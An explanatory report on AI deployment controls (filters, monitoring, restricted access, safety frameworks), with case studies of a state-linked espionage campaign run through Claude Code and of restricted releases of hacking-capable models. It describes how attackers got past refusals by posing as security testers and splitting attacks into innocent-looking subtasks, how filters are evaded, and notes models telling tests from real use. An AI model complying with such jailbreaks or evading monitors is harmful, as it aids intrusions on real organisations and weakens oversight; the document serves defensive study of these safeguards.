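# What controls on AI deployment can and cannot prevent: capability overhang, dual use, rivalry between states and loss of control

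## What deployment controls are and what they depend on

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, summarise a medical paper or draft a fraudulent email, so a developer cannot make it safe by choosing a harmless purpose for it in advance. Companies limit the harm mainly through deployment controls, which are measures applied when a company makes a model available or when someone uses it. These include restricting who gets an account, blocking certain answers, monitoring for abuse, limiting what the model can access on a computer, and taking the model out of service. Deployment-level governance means managing AI risk mainly through these controls and the decision whether to release a model at all.

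Deployment controls suit harms that arise after release and through a service that the company runs. Much of the difficulty comes from harms that arise before release or outside that service. Following a model from its training data to its users helps show where these harms arise.

### The stages of a model's life

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, divides AI development and deployment into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, they run this data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) when it makes mistakes. In post-training, they refine the model by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, alternating this with testing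 until the model meets their specifications. They then build the model into a system. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that joins several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other software. Many systems also include a scaffold, software around the model (tools, memory, instructions, sometimes several agents working together) that lets it carry out long tasks. The last two stages are deployment and, for as long as the system stays in use, monitoring and updates.

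A company can deploy a model in several ways. It often begins with internal deployment, using the model for its own work. It may then offer the model to the public through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. Those firms build their own products on it, such as customer-service chatbots. Or the company may publish the model's weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify.

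Deployment controls govern how people may use an AI model. They start at system integration, when developers add filters, and most take full effect only when outsiders start using the system. Safeguards at earlier stages, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, change what the model learns.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how they decide on this than about public releases. A model at this stage already has its abilities, and the tools employees use may carry fewer restrictions than the public product. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, warns of this in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now sorts its safeguards by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI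 risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) for models in research. For internal deployment, it describes close monitoring and tests of whether a model behaves as intended, and for public release, protection against misuse.

### The main kinds of control

Access rules determine who may use a model and how they reach it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed systems, which only the developer can use, to fully open ones, whose weights, training data and code anyone can download. A commercial chatbot falls in between, because almost anyone can open an account but the model stays on the company's servers. Under restricted access, only vetted users get the model, or a capability that the company withholds from everyone else. Anthropic, for example, exempts some trusted users from its filters.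 Under a plan from October 2024, its staff would vet partners by considering how trustworthy they are and whether their intended use, such as safety testing, is beneficial.

Filters check what goes into the model and what comes out. In an example from *AI governance challenges part 2*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, a user asks how to build an explosive device, the filter recognises the request, and the system refuses it. The filter is often itself a small AI model. In Anthropic's 2024 design, one filter reads the request and another scores the answer while the model is still writing it. Users can sometimes get past these checks with a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model complies anyway. According to Ziosi and colleagues, one public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

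Monitoring looks for abuse that the filters missed, and it can be slower than they are. Anthropic planned to have a cheap model skim conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one, with human reviewers for hard cases. Monitoring reduces risk only if an alert leads to action, such as a human review, a suspended account or a return to an earlier version of the system. It can also take a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of new monitoring at OpenAI at about 20%.

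Limits on permissions matter for agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a computer as well as answer questions. A company might let an agent draft emails but require a person to send them. It can also block agents from parts of its network or require a review of the code they write. Anthropic lists these last two measures among those that would deny a model the chance to sabotage the company using it.

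The last kind of control is withdrawal. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that replied to people on Twitter. After users deliberately fed it offensive phrases, it began to post offensive messages, and Microsoft removed it and apologised.

Microsoft could remove Tay because Microsoft ran it, and the other controls also depend to some degree on the company running the model. Solaiman explains that a company can track users, cap the number of requests and revoke access while the model is on its servers. Once people have downloaded the model, they can weaken or disable its filters, and the company can hardly track what they do with it.

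### From staged release to safety frameworks

The approach goes back to OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs but would now count as tiny. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes this staged release as a way to give researchers time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and to give society time to get used to such models.

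OpenAI used the time to give four research institutions access for studies of misuse, detection and bias, and to watch online forums for people planning to abuse the model. It found some discussion of misuse but very few attempts, though Solaiman and colleagues added that states and sophisticated criminal groups would be much harder to observe. Meanwhile, students elsewhere replicated GPT-2. One, at the Technical University of Munich, decided against publishing his copy, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that outsiders could do it. By the end, OpenAI's own researchers had concluded that secrecy no longer worked for a model they had already described, because motivated people could reproduce the results. So even this early control only delayed access, and the length of the delay depended on how fast others could catch up.

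In the following years large companies mostly kept their strongest models on their own servers. Solaiman found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful ones tended to stay closed. Staged release could also fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

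AI developers now set out their deployment controls in safety frameworks, published policies that link a model's tested capabilities to required safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more signed up later. METR counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Its separate index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that had not yet produced one, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China.

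A framework is a set of if-then rules. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, tests its models for that ability, and commits to certain safeguards if a model has it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It said that Astra, given suitable tools, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation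 before they continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (the reward-and-penalty method of post-training). Such safeguards apply well before release, at a stage that deployment controls do not cover.

The frameworks may bind companies only loosely. All twelve that METR examined include deployment safeguards, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and only seven address elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities so that tests don't understate them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and the scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do.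 Still, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Companies have since published fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

Laws have begun to make developers' frameworks partly enforceable. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is not yet clear exactly what would count as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a framework to the regulator. OpenAI has written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to fit both sets of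 rules.

### Four problems for deployment controls

Capability overhang is ability that existing models or hardware could deliver but nobody has yet drawn out or measured. Users may find it months after release through better prompts, better scaffolds or further training. Until then, the company has had no reason to guard against it.

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives a current example, in which the abilities that let a model find and fix security flaws for defenders also help attackers exploit them. A filter that blocks attackers may therefore also block defenders.

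Rivalry between states gives governments, and the companies they support, a reason to skip safeguards that might slow them down. One country's rules also may not apply to developers in another.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Most deployment controls screen users, but loss of control may not involve an ill-intentioned user.

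### Four questions for comparing cases

Four questions make it easier to compare cases as different as a chatbot scam and an agent that breaks out of a test. They are a convenience for this comparison and do not come from any published framework.

Filters and monitoring can catch a harmful request only if it passes through the operator's servers, so they don't work on downloaded copies of a model. The operator is whoever hosts the model and answers requests, usually the developer.

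Deployment controls depend on the operator knowing what the model can do. Operators choose safeguards based on tests, which can miss capabilities. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model try a problem several times and keeping the best attempt, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. Testing has since become harder because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

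Deployment controls also depend on whether access can be withdrawn later. The answer can differ from the answer to the question about the operator's service, because withdrawing access stops further use but does not undo past use. If a company closes the account of someone who has extracted dangerous instructions, that person still has the instructions.

How much a control helps can depend on whether other developers adopt it. A filter on one company's model does little against a determined user who can get the same help from a rival's unfiltered one. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to adopting the second set alone. Its reason is that the overall risk depends on many developers. Some frameworks go further, with an adjustment clause that lets a developer change its safeguards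 if a rival releases a comparable model without them. A control that rivals ignore can still be worth having if the delay gives defenders time to prepare, which is roughly what OpenAI wanted when it spread the release of GPT-2 over nine months.

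## Misuse through a company's own service: where deployment controls work best

Deployment controls are most likely to work when an attacker has to send every request through the developer's servers. Attackers did this in a spying operation that Anthropic noticed in September 2025. The company cut them off from its model, but by then they had broken into several organisations.

### The espionage campaign of autumn 2025

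Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, describes the link to China as likely. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write software and run commands, against about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

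Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the attackers got around that training. They pretended to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. They also built software that split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate by themselves, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave these jobs to several copies of Claude.

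People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it, but Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and using it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its output.

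Anthropic says the group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection, but does not say which system flagged it. At the peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type them. In the ten days after detection, Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on systems to detect automated attacks earlier.

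Bans could not undo what the group had already done. At one technology company, Claude had searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by its value to the spies. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to some victims' networks to other teams, who might not need Claude to use it. Anthropic gave no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long the attackers worked before anyone noticed.

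### How a company protects a hosted model

Claude Fable 5 shows how the protections around a hosted model have developed since then. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. On 9 June it launched Fable 5 and tried to offer a model of the same class to everyone. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, so the two products differ mainly in their safeguards.

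Protection starts with checking the account holder. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for instance, lets people who defend computer systems apply to use its Opus models for work that the filters might otherwise block.

Such checks can miss a great deal. Three days after Fable's launch, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Criminals can also take over a legitimate customer's identity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers who stole an organisation's API key, the code that identifies a customer's software, and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

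Classifiers, small AI models that serve as filters, check both the user's request and Fable's answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says they also check files, search results and stored notes, so text the user never typed can set off an alert.

When a classifier detects a request in a protected area, it stops Fable and a weaker model answers. At launch, the protected areas were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Requests in all of these areas went to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic now sends biology and chemistry requests to the newer Opus 5, while requests about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8. The weaker models have their own safeguards and may also refuse. For a harmless user flagged by mistake, an answer from Opus is usually much better than a refusal.

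Anthropic tells users when this switch happens, but at first it didn't do so in every case. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company had secretly limited how well Fable could help with AI research. Researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", and Anthropic withdrew the policy by the day after launch. It still restricts a narrow set of AI development tasks, but users now see the switch. Secrecy also prevents users from reporting false alarms, because they don't know about them.

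Some attacks become visible only across many requests, so Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic from business customers, for 30 days. This lets investigators look back for patterns. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the investigators' leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources.

Knowing which patterns to look for is hard. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score, and the espionage group got the maximum of 100. It had used 30 hacking techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many. The group stood out because its scaffold joined these techniques into an attack that mostly ran by itself.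 An alarm that counted suspicious techniques would probably not have singled it out. Anthropic is now developing signals for long chains of automated steps.

If investigators confirm the abuse, the company bans the accounts. It may also warn victims, tell the authorities and share technical details with other companies, which can then search their own systems for the same attackers. Sharing helps because a ban covers only one company's service, and a determined group may try to return under another name.

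### Fable 5's wide safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. If a jailbreak gets slightly past the boundary, it unlocks only requests in this margin, and the dangerous ones remain blocked. The company chose a much wider margin for Fable than for any earlier model because it would otherwise have had to delay the launch to make the classifiers more precise.

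The classifiers activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they heavily affected some professions. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that Fable rejected anything loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. SC Media also cited another specialist, Matt Suiche, who found that asking the model to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Biologists fared worse because Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions at launch.

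Before release, outside testers who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours testing the filters without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that unlocks a wide range of harmful answers. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch users before they do much harm.

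Soon after launch, Amazon researchers found a narrower way past the filters. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report prompted the government's export controls. Anthropic then tested other models and found that weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the code, so the bypass had exposed little that attackers could not get elsewhere. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. It restored access to Fable on 1 July. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the company's settlement with the government a fragile truce.

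In August, by contrast, Anthropic made its biology safeguards less restrictive. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules that define prohibited content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable now answers most everyday health questions but still sends requests about subjects such as virology and toxicology to the weaker model. The early filters had evidently caught many low-risk questions.

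Anthropic's September 2026 review of misuse covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found one case of distillation involving Fable or Mythos-class models and no other misuse of them. That is encouraging, but Fable was available for only about two months of that period, and the review can include only misuse Anthropic discovered.

### How well classifiers perform

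A useful classifier must catch harmful requests, allow harmless ones and add little to the cost of running the model. The best recent measurements cover all three, although they come from different models and subjects.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Anthropic's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe, which is a very small classifier, first checks each exchange using numbers that the main model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block the answer.

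The researchers ran this system on real traffic for a month without letting it block any requests. It would have refused 0.05% of them, compared with 0.38% for a version that Anthropic had described in 2025. It needed 3.5% of the computing power of the previous generation of classifiers. Testers then spent about 1,700 hours and made roughly 198,000 attempts to defeat it. They found one serious weakness, a method that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions, but they found no method that worked on all eight.

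Attackers have generally tried to defeat such filters by breaking a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or getting the model to disguise its answer. Cunningham and colleagues made both harder by having the classifier read the request and the answer together. Disguises can also make the model less useful. When the researchers tested two disguises on Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The gap suggests that a skilled attacker might find a disguise that lowers performance less.

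Cyber misuse is harder to classify because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Reflection AI's model Beam. The researchers divided long sessions into chunks, each with a single request or action, and used another AI model to label the chunks as harmful or harmless. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model given the same task.

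The probe wrongly flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in the main test, which included many difficult borderline cases, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Running the probe reduced the model's output by 4.8% when 64 people used the system at once, or by 0.6% if the company added a separate chip for it.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded without setting off an alert fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks in the test, at least one successful attack still went unnoticed. The attacking software had received no feedback from the probe. Real attackers can see when a safeguard stops them and change their approach, so they would probably do better.

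### Why most alerts concern innocent users

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if harmful use is rare enough. Suppose a service handles one million sessions, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The filter would flag 95 harmful sessions and about 5,000 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the error rates are not far from the measured ones.

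The filter catches 95 of the 100 harmful sessions, but it also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 5,000. Only about one in 54 of the 5,095 alerts is therefore correct. In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it flags, then the share of alerts that are correct is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, most alerts are false unless *f* is tiny too.

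| Harmless sessions flagged | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |

A company that banned everyone its filter flagged would therefore punish mostly innocent people. If a second check keeps 90% of the correct alerts in the example and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about 86 correct alerts and 50 false alarms remain, so most alerts are right. But the system then misses about 14 harmful sessions, compared with five for the first filter alone. The calculation assumes that the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier are more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which is one reason to combine a probe with a classifier.

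The company can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. A single alert may justify sending one request to a weaker model, since the user loses little if the alert is wrong. A ban requires stronger evidence, such as repeated alerts on the same account or the findings of a human investigation.

### Late detection and other models

The espionage campaign met most of the conditions for control. The group's requests to Claude passed through Anthropic's servers, so the company could examine them, find connected accounts and withdraw access. Anthropic also knew that criminals could use Claude for hacking, because it had found an earlier case that June in which people directed the work more closely. But it had underestimated how quickly attackers would automate such work at scale.

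Detection came too late for the organisations that the group had already entered, and attackers have since become faster. In one later case, hackers stole a software company's data in bulk within hours of first entering its systems. An investigation that takes days can limit such a campaign but can't prevent its first thefts. Anthropic now immediately blocks some requests to its most capable models, such as requests to develop ransomware. A filter that acts on single requests still has trouble with the espionage group's method, in which each small job looked innocent.

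By September 2026 Anthropic had also seen criminals, political activists and spies from other countries use the method, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of the scaffold. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that once people know a scaffold's design, it can circulate freely even if the model it was built for stays on a company's servers.

Attackers can then connect the scaffold to a different model. One company's filter may achieve little for simpler tasks. In Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable. Other companies may also promise weaker safeguards, since Stelling and colleagues gave developers' safety frameworks a wide range of scores. Attackers can avoid company filters by downloading an open-weight model, and Goemans and colleagues warn that giving such a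 model more computing time for each task can bring it closer to the strongest hosted models. Anthropic can observe only the use of Claude, so once a banned group switches to another provider, stopping it depends on that provider's monitoring.

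## A model held back for its hacking ability: Claude Mythos Preview

Banning attackers after they have broken into a network does not undo the theft, so a company may prefer to keep a dangerous ability away from them. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software.

### Anthropic's decision

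The model's hacking ability came from its general skill at writing and reasoning about code. It could find vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker misuse a program, and write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, gives three examples. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. It found another flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

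The improvement was especially large in writing exploits. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) cites an Anthropic test on flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned the flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

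The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. One simulation requires 32 steps to take over a company's network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Anthropic named its restricted-access programme Project Glasswing. Eleven other organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. Open-source software is code that anyone may use and modify, and most commercial programs contain some of it.

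### Why restrict access

Restricted access avoids the difficulty of telling defenders from attackers with filters, because Anthropic chooses who can use the model. It also gives defenders a head start. If they find a flaw first and everyone installs the fix, an attacker who later gets an equally good model can't exploit that flaw. A general release would have given both sides the model on the same day, and few defenders could have used it if Anthropic had kept it to itself. The benefit depends on how long the lead lasts and how many flaws defenders fix in that time. Attackers can still exploit flaws that defenders have found but not fixed when the lead ends.

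The approach also requires the company to keep everyone else out. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few members of a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. According to Fortune (2026), they succeeded partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

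Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) noted that the group did not use the model for hacking. But a spy or criminal who got in the same way might have. The risk of a leak grows as a programme admits more organisations, because each one adds people who could share access. The model stayed on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so they could at least shut intruders out.

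### The first results and the expansion

Anthropic's 22 May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Mozilla's result is more useful than Cloudflare's for judging the programme because it counts flaws that the developers fixed.

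Anthropic had also been using the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By the same date the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in them and rated 6,202 as serious. Human reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those rated serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but rated only 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

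In June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

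Even 200 organisations are few compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expected to need tools of this kind. In October it replaced the single list of partners with an application system. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer blocked requests than in the public products. Glasswing's members moved to a level called Specialized Access. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) explains that users accept closer monitoring in return for weaker filters. Monitoring matters more in a large programme because the company cannot know each applicant as well as it knew its first partners.

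Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had helped to uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities. The public can check these findings mainly for open-source software, where Anthropic publishes how many flaws maintainers have fixed.

### Why patching became the bottleneck

The latest figures come from a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November. They cover flaws of every severity that Mythos Preview and other Claude models found in open-source projects.

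| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Flagged by a Claude model | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without an outside check | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms had checked only about a sixth of what the models flagged. They confirmed 94% of the flaws they checked, but this rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic sends them the flaws that seem serious first. The 94% also includes real flaws that somebody else had already reported or that the maintainers do not intend to fix.

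Maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported, up from 6% (97 of 1,596) in May (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). But over the same period, the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Maintainers patched roughly three a day in that time, and at that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. This estimate is rough because many reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

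Flaws take much more human work to check and fix than to find. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, look for an existing fix and write a report. The maintainer then has to understand the report, design a patch that does not break anything else, and release it. In May, serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

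Maintainers were also receiving AI-written reports from other people. Many were worthless at first, but by April the reports had improved so much that they could no longer be dismissed. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said he was spending hours a day on security reports and called many of them "really good".

Companies can move faster when they fix their own code, because they have paid staff and do not need to persuade an outside volunteer to act. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported a similar effort inside Anthropic. An internal security issue may be much smaller than a vulnerability in a public project, so the totals are not directly comparable.

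A patch protects only those who install it, and hospitals and utilities often cannot switch off their systems for an update. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations running industrial control systems applied patches at least monthly. Attackers can study a published flaw and attack machines that still have it. By one estimate IAPS cites, the average time from a flaw's disclosure to a working exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026.

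Software companies and researchers usually keep a new flaw secret for up to 90 days while the developer prepares a fix. Anthropic follows this convention but plans to shorten the period to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027. Users would then learn about unfixed flaws sooner, but developers would have less time to fix them before attackers learn the details.

Anthropic has gradually moved its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. In August it put $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security, a move TNW (2026) linked to the slow pace of patching. In October Anthropic (2026) announced a wider effort, the Cyber Mission, and acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The new effort sends engineers to organisations that protect power grids, water systems and transport, and offers free scans to open-source projects.

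Free scans may add to the maintainers' work. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, reports that curl's developers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the new scanner, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Curl is a hard test because its developers had already searched the code with several AI tools, but the result shows what can happen when outside firms no longer check reports first.

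VulnCheck also disputes the number of patches. The dashboard shows 629, but VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's separate list of individual flaws. On either count, patching lags far behind reporting. Delay also wastes work. The list had two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November, probably in part because other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

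### How long the lead lasted

In April Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported that GPT-5.5 completed the UK institute's 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. A difference of one success in so few attempts is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better at this attack. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking exercises.

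Later tests showed a larger gap. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, explains that some early comparisons used a weaker, internal version of Mythos Preview, and that both models scored close to the maximum on several of the tests. The version that Glasswing's partners received completed a second attack simulation in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done.

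Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. This suggests that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was roughly four months of ordinary progress. The uncertainty is large, since Mythos Preview alone could plausibly be anywhere from three to 13 months ahead of the trend. The lead was probably longer than the first comparison suggested but shorter than Anthropic had expected.

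Defenders, however, keep their head start until attackers can use such a model freely, and a rival's release does not necessarily allow that. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5. Through its Trusted Access programme, it gave vetted defenders versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 that refused fewer security requests. It also helped US federal agencies, state and local governments, and allied countries to join the programme. Because OpenAI restricted its model in a similar way, the release did not end the defenders' head start.

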